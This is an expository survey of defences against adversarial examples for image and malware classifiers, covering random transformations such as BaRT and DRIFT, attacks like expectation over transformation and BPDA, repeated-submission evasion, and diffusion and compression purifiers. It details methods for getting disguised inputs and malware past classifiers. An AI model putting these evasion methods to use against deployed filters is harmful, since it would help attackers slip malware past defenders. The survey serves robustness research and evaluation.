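These percentages probably overstate how well the system detects disguised malware. The best version missed about 14% of the unaltered malware in the test set, yet it caught 93% or more of the disguised apps. The attacker's own network already recognised all 500 apps in the attack test as malicious, so they were probably easier to detect than average. The researchers also ran only 23 of the altered apps to confirm that they were still malicious.

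The bigger weakness is that the attackers, who had the training data and the list of features, prepared their attacks on a substitute model, an ordinary network without hashes or an autoencoder. They didn't try to move an app to a different leaf or to keep its reconstruction error low. Li and colleagues left white-box tests to later work. Feature squeezing and SHIELD also did well against attackers who ignored the defence, so the 93% measures how well HashTran-DNN stops that kind of attacker and is a poor guide to how it would fare against one who knows about the trees.

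## Randomly chosen transformations

An attacker who knows a fixed transformation can prepare an input for it in advance. To prevent this, some defenders draw a new transformation for every input. The pipeline becomes g(T_θ(x)), where θ stands for the random choices, such as the angle by which T_θ rotates a picture. A white-box attacker knows every transformation that might come up and how likely each one is, but not which one the next input will get. (HashTran-DNN also relies on random choices, but its defender makes them once, before training, so an attacker can learn them.)

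### Random crops, deleted features and BaRT

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) examines two early defences that transform images at random. One, from a set of transformations by Guo, Rana and colleagues, cuts 30 random patches of 90 × 90 pixels out of a 299 × 299 picture, classifies each patch and takes a majority vote. The other, by Xie and colleagues, resizes the picture at random and surrounds it with a random amount of black padding. It came second in a 2017 robustness competition, but its designers had not tested it against attackers who knew about the resizing.

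In *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) defend a malware detector with random feature nullification. For each file, the defender sets a randomly chosen share of the features to zero and classifies the file using the rest, during both training and use.

The data were logs of Windows programs, each with 10,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to ten events to a malicious log. With 80% of the features deleted, the network detected 62.3% of the altered malware, compared with 30.0% for an undefended network. Accuracy on unaltered logs fell only from 94.0% to 93.1%. Deletion at this rate removes, on average, eight of ten added events, but it removes the features that identify the malware at the same rate, so it isn't obvious why it should hurt the attacker more than the defender.

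Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, had much worse results with nullification on a small set of Android apps. Their detector missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, up from 11.7% without the defence, and four of their twelve attacks evaded it every time. They described each app by only 330 permissions, so they probably had less redundancy to make up for the deleted features. The test included only about 50 malicious apps, and deleting a smaller share of the features might have worked better.

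The most elaborate defence of this kind is BaRT, introduced in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019). It combines 25 individually weak image transformations, such as JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes. For each image, BaRT randomly chooses several transformations, their settings and the order in which to apply them.

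If the defender picks k of n transformations in any order, there are n!/(n − k)! possible sequences, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out. With n = 25, there are about 6.4 million sequences of five and 12 trillion sequences of ten, not counting the random settings. Raff and colleagues hoped that no single change to a picture could work against so many combinations. They reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier defences.

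### Expectation over transformation

The attacker doesn't have to guess the draw, because one change may work for most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for such a change by maximising the average loss,

max over δ in S of E_θ[ L(g(T_θ(x + δ)), y) ],

where S is again the set of permitted changes, y the correct label and L the loss. Nobody can compute this average over trillions of sequences, but an attacker can estimate its gradient from m random draws:

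∇ₓ E_θ[ L(g(T_θ(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(g(T_θⱼ(x)), y), for j = 1, …, m.

The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Draw m transformations in the same way as the defender does.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss through each one, using BPDA where a transformation has no useful gradient.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Take a small step that raises the loss, and bring the input back within the perturbation budget.

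With m draws per round, the attacker has computed k × m gradients after k rounds. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke the random cropping and random resizing defences using 1,000 rounds of 30 draws, or 30,000 gradients per picture.

The number of draws the attacker needs depends on how much the gradients differ from draw to draw, not on how many sequences are possible. A small sample can be enough even if the set of transformations is huge, just as a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The random error in the average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

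Wang and colleagues argued that random deletion makes the gradient impossible to compute, but for a linear score w·x, the gradient for one draw is w with the deleted entries set to zero. If each feature survives with probability 0.2, the average over many draws is 0.2w, which points in the same direction as w. An attacker who averages therefore learns which features matter most. The attacker in their experiment guessed a single draw, so at an 80% deletion rate it could use only a fifth of the features, which alone makes their 62.3% likely to be an overestimate.

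### How random the early defences were

Researchers had assumed that EOT was necessary to break random defences. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating published attacks on five defences with m = 1, so that each step used a single draw. Otherwise, they changed only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | Gradients per input, with EOT | Success | Gradients per input, without EOT | Success |
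|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the strongest neurons | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Only the first two defences transform the input at random. The fourth is deterministic, but the original attack on it averaged over many noisy copies of the input.

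An ordinary attack works here because it already averages over the random transformations. Each small step follows the gradient for a different draw, and over 200 steps the parts of the gradients that depend on the draw largely cancel out. Random rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction was no better as a defence. With 50 gradients per picture, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong label every time, whether it took 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five draws each.

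EOT did help against a defence with more randomness. Gao and colleagues added strong random noise to each picture, as in randomised smoothing, and tried to make the classifier choose one particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradients per picture, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one. More randomness can therefore make the attacker's search harder, but it also makes it harder to classify pictures correctly.

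### Why training weakens the defence

A classifier that has never seen rotated or swirled pictures makes many mistakes on them. Defenders therefore train it on transformed inputs until it gives the same answer whatever the draw. A classifier F is fully invariant to the transformation if

F(T_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ and every x.

But then the pipeline gives exactly the same answers as F would without any transformation, so any input that fools F also fools the pipeline. Gao and colleagues describe the training in their own summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, as "teaching the model to ignore pre-processing altogether".

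They work this out for a simple case with one feature x and two equally common classes. x is normally distributed with variance 1, around −1 in one class and +1 in the other. The attacker can shift x by up to 1. Without a defence, the best classifier uses the sign of x. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance 1.

At first the classifier still classifies by the sign of its input. Training on the transformed data moves its threshold from 0 to 1, which corrects for the average shift. Finally, the defender takes a majority vote over many draws of θ, which removes the remaining randomness. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, shown in the last column of the table. The middle column, calculated from their formulas, gives those inputs as a share of all inputs.

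| Stage | Correct before the attack | Correct before and after it | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Random shift, no training | 71.1% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Random shift, with training | 76.0% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
| Training and majority vote | 84.1% | 50.0% | 59.4% |

By their measure, the random shift improves robustness, but training and voting then remove the improvement. Gao and colleagues prove that, in their model, robustness always strictly falls as invariance rises. The defence looks even worse in the middle column, where it protects no additional inputs at any stage. The last column rises only because the pipeline gets more inputs wrong before the attack.

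Real images could behave differently from this one-feature model, so Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes taken from ImageNet. Training on transformed pictures brought accuracy on unattacked pictures above 90%, but also raised the success rate of the same attack to nearly 100%. They found a similar trade-off with random noise, although the attacks did not become as successful.

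### A better attack on BaRT

BaRT had looked strong when Raff and colleagues tested it with EOT and BPDA. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defence in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* and found that it had looked strong because the BPDA approximation was poor. The original test had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on nearby input pixels, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves parts of the picture a long way.

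On Imagenette, with each pixel changed by up to 16 out of 255, the rebuilt BaRT had an accuracy of 52% under the original kind of attack. Accuracy fell to 36% when the attack used the identity function in place of the imitation networks, and to 25% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this type. They used only transformations with usable gradients and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. Standard EOT reduced the defence's accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3%. Their attack averages the classifier's scores over the draws before computing the loss and carries over part of each step into the next, which makes the estimated gradients vary less from draw to draw.

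BaRT did make attacks take roughly a thousand times as much computation. Ten steps are usually enough against an ordinary classifier, but the new attack kept improving for more than a thousand steps, each using around ten gradients. Small changes to the input could still fool the classifier.

The extra computation also hinders adversarial training. It limited Sitawarin and colleagues to 50 steps, and the resulting classifier reached 8.7% robust accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 37.1% for adversarial training without random transformations. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 41.3% compared with 45.3%.

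### Repeated attempts

Randomness also means that an attacker can get a disguised file past the filter by resubmitting it unchanged, without needing gradients. This doesn't work against a fixed pipeline, which gives the same result every time. If the file gets through in 30% of draws, the probability that it fails on all ten of ten independent tries is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so it has about a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

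Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a random defence the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A robust accuracy of 70% can mean that the defence always stops attacks on 70% of inputs, or that it has a 70% chance of stopping an attack on any input at each random draw. After ten tries, the first kind of defence still stops attacks on 70% of inputs, and the second on about 3%. Researchers usually report an average over draws, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

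Suspending accounts after two flagged uploads gives limited protection because the file in the example still has a 1 − 0.7², or 51%, chance of getting through before the suspension. The rule hardly hinders an attacker who can easily open new accounts. A spammer who sends the same message to a million addresses makes repeated attempts anyway.

### Voting and fixed draws

One remedy is to classify each input under many randomly drawn transformations and take the majority result. With 25 draws, the file that passes 30% of single draws passes the majority vote only 1.7% of the time, and its chance of passing at least once in ten tries falls from 97% to 16%. Voting also makes the results for harmless files more consistent, but it takes 25 times as much computation.

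Taking a majority vote over random draws helps an attacker who can find a file that passes more than half of them. A file that passes 60% of draws passes the vote 85% of the time. With enough draws, the vote becomes a fixed classifier, so an unlucky draw no longer stops the attack. The classifier's decision boundary lies where half the draws go each way, and EOT is well suited to finding inputs beyond such a boundary.

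Even when a classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, its output can still vary at random if the input is near the decision boundary. Lucas and colleagues tested votes over up to 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. Under repeated attack attempts, classifiers that drew fresh noise each time were always less robust than versions that reused the same noise patterns.

The defender can instead fix the draw for each input, for example by computing θ from a hash of the file, so that resending an identical file gives the same answer. But changing one irrelevant byte gives a new hash and a new draw, so ten slightly different copies have the same 97% chance as before. A white-box attacker can also compute θ for each copy in private and send only one that passes. The defender can prevent this by making θ depend on a key, but only as long as the key stays secret.

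Using the same random draws for every input makes the transformation fixed, and an attacker who knows the draws can treat it like any other fixed transformation. Lucas and colleagues found that this often reduces robustness only slightly. When the classifier voted over about five or more noisy copies of an input, gradient attacks did equally well against fixed and fresh noise. But for a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model, robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise.

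Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning and that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. That seems right for a filter that attackers can query freely. The 21-point difference in the last experiment is harder to interpret, because fresh noise may have hindered the attack without removing any evading inputs.

Randomness does help somewhat against an attacker who knows little about the transformation and can make few queries, because each answer is then unreliable evidence of where the boundary lies. Gao and colleagues agree, but they warn that an attacker may be able to work out the transformation from outside and average out the randomness on a private copy.

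### DRIFT and disagreeing gradients

If EOT works because the gradients for different draws are similar, a defender could try to make them less similar. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) trains four small filters for this purpose, each of which alters the image slightly. The pipeline applies one filter at random and passes the result to an existing, unchanged classifier.

Training rewards the filters for keeping the classifier's answers correct, including on attacked pictures, and penalises similarity between their gradients. For filters i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, the measure of similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

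Γ = ( gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖) )².

It is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT on ImageNet with four classifiers, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The table gives robust accuracy under 40-step projected gradient descent. The attacks on JPEG compression and BaRT used both BPDA and EOT, and the attack on DRIFT used EOT.

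| Classifier | JPEG | BaRT, five transformations | DRIFT | DRIFT, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 0% | 6.0% | 53.8% | 84.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 0% | 11.2% | 50.4% | 81.0% |
| DeiT-S | 0% | 5.2% | 48.2% | 82.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0% | 7.3% | 56.7% | 80.5% |

The results for JPEG and BaRT fit the earlier studies. DRIFT's own figures are much higher, seemingly because of the penalty on similar gradients. Without that penalty, robust accuracy on ResNet-v2 was only 3.7%. The filters take less than a millisecond per picture to run.

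However, these attacks averaged gradients over only five random draws per step. When Guesmi and Shafique used more draws on ViT-B/16, robust accuracy fell from 57.6% with five to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty, and it might have fallen further with more. Since there are only four filters, an attacker could instead compute all four gradients at every step. This would give the exact average with less computation than five random draws, which include about three different filters on average. Running that attack for a thousand steps instead of 40 would be a much better test.

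Guesmi and Shafique also added BPDA to the attack on DRIFT, and robust accuracy rose by 3 to 9 points. DRIFT's filters have exact gradients, so BPDA's approximation probably only weakened the attack. They checked that the gradients were neither vanishing nor misleading, which makes the usual kind of gradient masking less likely. But even when the gradients for each filter are accurate, they can still slow the search for a single change that works against all the filters.

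Their theory limits how well a change prepared for one filter works on the others, but it doesn't rule out a change prepared for all four. Suppose the four scores are linear and their gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, which is the best result the penalty can achieve. A change along the sum of the four gradients then affects every score at half the rate of a change aimed at that score alone. Fooling all four filters therefore takes a change twice as long, in Euclidean terms, as fooling one, which would be a modest gain in robustness.

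An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need to fool all four filters. A change that reliably fools one filter and none of the others succeeds in a quarter of draws, so it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

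## Generative models that clean inputs before classification

A generative model learns from examples what ordinary data look like. In purification, the defender uses such a model as the transformation T, which moves each input towards ordinary data before the classifier receives it. Defenders hope this removes the attacker's changes but keeps the content of the input.

### Moving an input back towards normal data

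A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, but almost every combination of 3,072 numbers looks like static. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite estimates that pictures in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, vary along only about 30 independent directions, and that ImageNet photographs vary along about 45. An attack that changes every pixel slightly will mostly move a picture in directions where real pictures hardly vary.

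Suppose clean data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and the model moves an input in small steps towards where data are more common. Each step multiplies the input's distance from the average along a direction by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance in that direction and h is the step size. With h = 0.005, the factors are 0.995 and 0.5, so after ten steps 95% of a change along the first direction remains, but only 0.1% of a change along the second.

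PCA also removes low-variance directions, but it removes the same ones from every input, while a generative model can remove different ones from an image of a frog than from an image of a lorry. Neither method helps when the altered input still resembles normal data, as when malware closely imitates a harmless app. A purifier for a malware filter would have to learn from both malicious and harmless files, or it might turn malware into something the filter correctly classifies as harmless.

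### Autoencoders and other early purifiers

An autoencoder, like the one HashTran-DNN uses to reconstruct its hashes, learns to reconstruct normal data. It therefore tends to lose details that are rare in normal data, including some of the attacker's changes. But it is an ordinary neural network, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through the classifier.

Other early purifiers used models that predict a picture pixel by pixel, or searched for the most similar picture that a generator could produce. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) lists results for two earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10. BPDA attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 reduced accuracy from 95% to 9% for one and from 94% to 15% for the other.

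Hill and colleagues' purifier moves each picture towards more probable ones in 1,500 small, partly random steps. A classifier using it had 84.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 54.9% under BPDA with EOT, compared with 45.8% for the original form of adversarial training. With only ten steps, the purifier gave almost no protection, even against an attacker who ignored the purifier.

### Diffusion purification step by step

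Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding known amounts of random noise to pictures and teaching a network to predict the noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process:

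1. Mix the incoming picture x with random noise n, giving √a·x + √(1 − a)·n. The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with the diffusion model.
3. Classify the resulting picture.

The classifier needs no retraining, so a defender can put DiffPure in front of an existing one.

With common settings for CIFAR-10, a is about 0.90. Step 1 then multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1, by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attack with a budget of 8/255 changes a value by at most 0.063 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attack can make.

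Comparing single pixels is misleading, though, because the attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a coordinated pattern. The whole pattern can have a Euclidean length of 0.063 × √3,072, or about 3.5, while the noise along the pattern's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The noise therefore hides the change to each pixel but not the whole pattern, which the denoising has to remove.

### Choosing the noise level

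Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and clean pictures become more alike as the noise increases, which is a reason to add a lot of it. They also prove a bound that is a reason to add little. With high probability, the purified picture x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂γ,

where x is the original picture, δ the attacker's change, γ a measure of the total noise, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms grow with the noise. The first doesn't shrink, so the theorem limits how much damage purification does but doesn't show that it removes the attack.

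In practice, purification moves attacked pictures further from the clean originals, so any protection DiffPure gives doesn't come from restoring them. Liu and Wei measured an average distance of 1.08 between attacked and clean CIFAR-10 pictures before purification and 3.64 after it. A standard measure of visual similarity also fell, from 0.97 to 0.80.

The noise level is therefore a compromise. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied it on CIFAR-10 and found that as the noise increased, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while robust accuracy at first rose. The best level depends on the attack, so the defender can't tune it just once.

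Two later purifiers try to avoid the compromise. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds strong noise only where the classifier's attention is concentrated and weak noise elsewhere. NADD (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure everywhere, but during denoising it pulls the picture towards a random point near the input. The pull has to stop before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the attacker's changes along with the picture.

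### Better gradients and lower robustness

In its original evaluation on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and beat earlier adversarially trained classifiers by up to 5.4 percentage points. But diffusion purifiers are hard to attack properly. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this to the memory an attack needs, gradients that vanish or explode along the chain of steps, and randomness.

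Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory because it requires the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs only a fixed amount of memory because it solves a second equation to retrace the denoising steps. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice numerical errors make it inaccurate.

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using gradients from a surrogate process instead of the adjoint method. The surrogate removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary gradient computation fits in memory. The attacker then tests the altered image on the full purifier. They ran projected gradient descent for 200 steps, averaging over 20 random draws at each step, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the surrogate.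 Even with the surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left robust accuracy about 17 points higher than projected gradient descent did.

They found similar drops for other purifiers that researchers had tested with BPDA. ADP and GDMP also use diffusion or closely related models, while DISCO does not.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Robust accuracy with gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
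| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between the columns is due to gradient masking, since the adversarial images that the weaker attack missed were within the same perturbation budget. Hill and colleagues' purifier works much like ADP, so its accuracy of 54.9%, also measured with BPDA, is probably too high.

BPDA broke JPEG compression and other simple transformations, but it does badly against diffusion purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. When computing gradients, BPDA usually replaces the defence with the identity function, which is close to what a blurring filter or JPEG does. But a diffusion purifier makes large, structured changes even to a clean picture, so the gradient at its output is a poor guide to how the input should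 change.

Their experiments on ImageNet-style photographs, with a budget of 4/255, fit this explanation. They prepared every attack on a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and tried the altered pictures on other purifiers. BPDA with EOT succeeded 78% of the time against an averaging filter and 54% against JPEG, but only 16% against DiffPure. When the attack used real gradients through the small purifier, success against DiffPure rose to 64%. This attack took 2.3 minutes per picture, about the same as BPDA, so by 2026 search time was no longer much of an obstacle.

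The surrogate process may have missed some images that evade the classifier, but *ADBM* (2024) got almost the same result as Lee and Kim with a different attack. This attack computed the full gradient by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the others when needed. Under it, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.8%, within about a point of the figure obtained with the surrogate.

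The same tests suggest that the long chain of steps adds little robustness. With a version of DiffPure that adds no fresh noise during denoising, robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was also similar, at 93.5% and 91.8%. The extra steps mainly increased the computation needed to run the purifier and to attack it.

DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits how different the picture looks, as measured by a neural network, rather than the change to each pixel. It makes broad, smooth changes that a denoiser is less likely to treat as noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both had 0% robust accuracy against DiffBreak on CIFAR-10. *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better.

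The 0% result means that essentially every input has an altered version that evades under DiffBreak's rules. It isn't comparable with the 46% at 8/255, because the permitted changes differ. When Wang and colleagues required DiffBreak's pictures to look as close to the originals as those from their own attack at 4/255, DiffBreak got past DiffPure 53% of the time, less often than their attack did.

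### Compression, randomness and geometry

Liu and Wei tried to explain the robustness that remains. They first fixed the purifier's random noise and purified many slightly altered copies of the same picture. The average distance of the copies from their centre was 1.00 before purification and 0.24 after it. When they purified a single picture repeatedly and let the noise vary, the average distance was 3.28. A diffusion purifier therefore compresses small differences between inputs when the noise is fixed, but changes in the noise affect the output much more than the attacker does.

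They measured compression by the ratio

‖T(x + η) − T(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where η is a small random change to the picture x. For DiffPure's standard sampling method, the average ratio was 0.23. A change of 8/255 would therefore reach the classifier at roughly the size of a change of less than 2/255, and the undefended classifier already withstands some changes that small.

This gives a way to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei measured the smallest change that would fool the classifier on each purified image, then counted how many images would withstand a change of the compressed size. They compared these predictions with the results of attacks in which the attacker knew the exact noise the purifier would use.

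| Version of the purifier | Compression ratio | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added before and during denoising | 0.23 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| No noise added before denoising | 0.20 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| No noise added during denoising | 0.28 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are accurate enough to make compression a convincing explanation. The measured figures are also the best evidence that diffusion purifiers provide some real robustness, because randomness does not contribute to them and an undefended classifier scores close to zero at this budget. The version without initial noise did best, even though Nie and colleagues had presented that noise as the step that removes the attack's effect.

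Randomness accounts for the rest of the purifier's apparent robustness. When the purifier drew fresh noise for each picture, the standard version's robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary projected gradient descent and 59.3% with EOT, compared with 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. Lee and Kim measured 46.8%, so the EOT attack here could probably have been stronger. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under BPDA fell from 59.0% with EOT to 29.5% with known noise. Since BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers, even 29.5% is probably too high.

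The geometric part of the explanation concerns why EOT doesn't close the gap. Around a typical picture, Liu and Wei argue, one direction leads quickly to the decision boundary and most others hardly matter. An attack of length ‖δ‖ then succeeds if

ρ‖δ‖ > γ,

where γ is now the distance to the boundary along the best direction and ρ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the attacker's change. They checked this on an undefended classifier by gradually turning random changes towards the best direction, and accuracy dropped abruptly, as the formula predicts.

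In a diffusion purifier, each draw of the noise has its own best attack direction. Attacks prepared for two different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, and an expectation-over-transformation (EOT) attack had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with the best attack on a given draw. By the formula, the EOT attack succeeds only if the input's distance to the decision boundary is within about a sixth of the attacker's budget.

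*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports a similar test with known noise, in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. It concludes that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attacks and cannot remove them. The first claim is well supported, but the second seems too strong because compression closely predicts the remaining robustness.

Whether the purifier's randomness contributes only gradient masking, as Liu and Wei say, depends on the attacker. An attacker who has one attempt and can't predict the noise needs a single change to the image that works for most draws. When an attack was prepared for one known draw and the purifier used another, accuracy was 77.4%, so fresh noise does protect against this attacker unless a better search finds changes that work for more draws. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets new draws until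 the attack succeeds. For a purifier that anyone can query, the figures with known noise are therefore the more cautious basis for a decision.

Hill and colleagues recommend averaging the classifier's output over many runs of a random purifier, about 150 in their experiments. Like a majority vote, this prevents an attacker from resubmitting the same input until a run happens to misclassify it, but it also gives the attacker a nearly fixed classifier to attack.

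### Compression models that invent realistic detail

JPEG discards detail by fixed rules. A learned compression model instead trains one network to encode a picture in few bits and another to reconstruct it. Developers may train the pair to minimise

L = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism,

where rate is the number of bits, distortion the difference from the original picture, and λ and β are weights. Realism measures how closely the reconstructed pictures as a group resemble natural ones. A model with high realism fills in plausible leaves on a tree, even if they aren't the leaves in the original, where a model with low realism might leave a blur.

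In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several such models as purifiers on ImageNet. One of them, CRDR, has a setting for realism, so they could compare two versions of the same network. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 images under white-box projected gradient descent.

| Attack | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 4/255, 10 steps | 16.2% | 36.1% |
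| 4/255, 100 steps | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 4/255, 400 steps | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| 8/255, 400 steps | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Part of the difference is because the classifier is more accurate on realistic pictures even without an attack. High realism still helps after allowing for this. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 31% of its original accuracy, while the low-realism version kept 17%.

Räber and colleagues argue that this robustness is genuine. CRDR isn't random, attacks using its true gradients worked about as well as those using any approximation at 4/255, and accuracy barely fell between 200 and 400 steps. These are good reasons to think that a longer attack of the same kind would reduce accuracy little further, although the loss was much more uneven than for the classifier alone, so some gradient masking is likely. The robustness is also small. A ten-step attack would have given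 a figure nearly twice as high, and little robustness remains at 8/255.

Another model, Hyperprior, kept 78.9% accuracy after 400 attack steps at 4/255, but this test was misleading because the model's gradients were useless to the attack. Replacing them with random numbers made no difference to the result. When Räber and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

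Putting the CRDR purifier in front of eleven of the most robust adversarially trained classifiers lowered the accuracy of every one. Defenders who already use adversarial training therefore have no reason to add it.

### Running cost

A purifier runs on every input, harmless or not. Nguyen and colleagues timed diffusion purifiers on ImageNet pictures using one H100 data-centre graphics processor. The purifier that Lee and Kim proposed after breaking DiffPure cleans each picture eight times, with gradually increasing noise.

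| Purifier | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| DiffPure | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight rounds | 46.98 |
| NADD | 1.08 |

A website that receives a million pictures a day would need about 48 of these processors running constantly for DiffPure, 544 for Lee and Kim's purifier and 13 for NADD. Averaging DiffPure's results over 150 runs would take about ten minutes per picture.

Learned compression is much faster. On an RTX 3090, an older consumer graphics card, CRDR took 1.5 seconds to process 100 images, and the classifier itself took 0.5 seconds. Lee and Kim's purifier took more than an hour for the same number.

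Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur away fine detail and restore it with a diffusion model built to sharpen pictures. They report that this is 44 times as fast on average as existing diffusion defences. Pei and colleagues cut time and memory by 90% by shortening a repeated part of the denoising. The full gradient then fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so testing the purifier takes less computation, but so does attacking it.

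### Comparison with adversarial training

Nguyen and colleagues compare purifiers with adversarially trained classifiers of the same architecture. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For the random purifiers, projected gradient descent includes expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Defence | No attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
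| Adversarial training, best result | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.1% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |

NADD is more accurate than adversarial training under AutoAttack but less accurate under projected gradient descent. A defence should be judged by whichever attack lowers its accuracy more, which leaves adversarial training at 63.4% and NADD at 59.5%. Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD on 512 pictures, so its figure has a sampling error of about two points, and the gap between the defences is not large relative to that error. But they left attacks tailored to NADD for future work, and NADD relies on more randomness than DiffPure, so its figure is more likely to fall than that of adversarial training.

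Purification does better than adversarial training when the kind of budget changes. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 0.5, NADD's lower result was 81.0%, compared with 78.8% for the best classifier of the same architecture trained against that kind of change. Adversarial training needs a separate classifier for each kind of budget to get these results, while NADD's basic method stays the same.

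On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, NADD reached 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 38.7% for DiffPure. But Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack too weak for evaluating diffusion purifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues report no ImageNet result for projected gradient descent.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an attack without access to DiffPure fooled DiffPure in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 64% of pictures. At the same budget, a white-box attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded on only 32%. The white-box attack ran for ten steps instead of 40, so the true gap may be smaller. The adversarially trained classifier also avoids the four seconds that DiffPure adds per picture.

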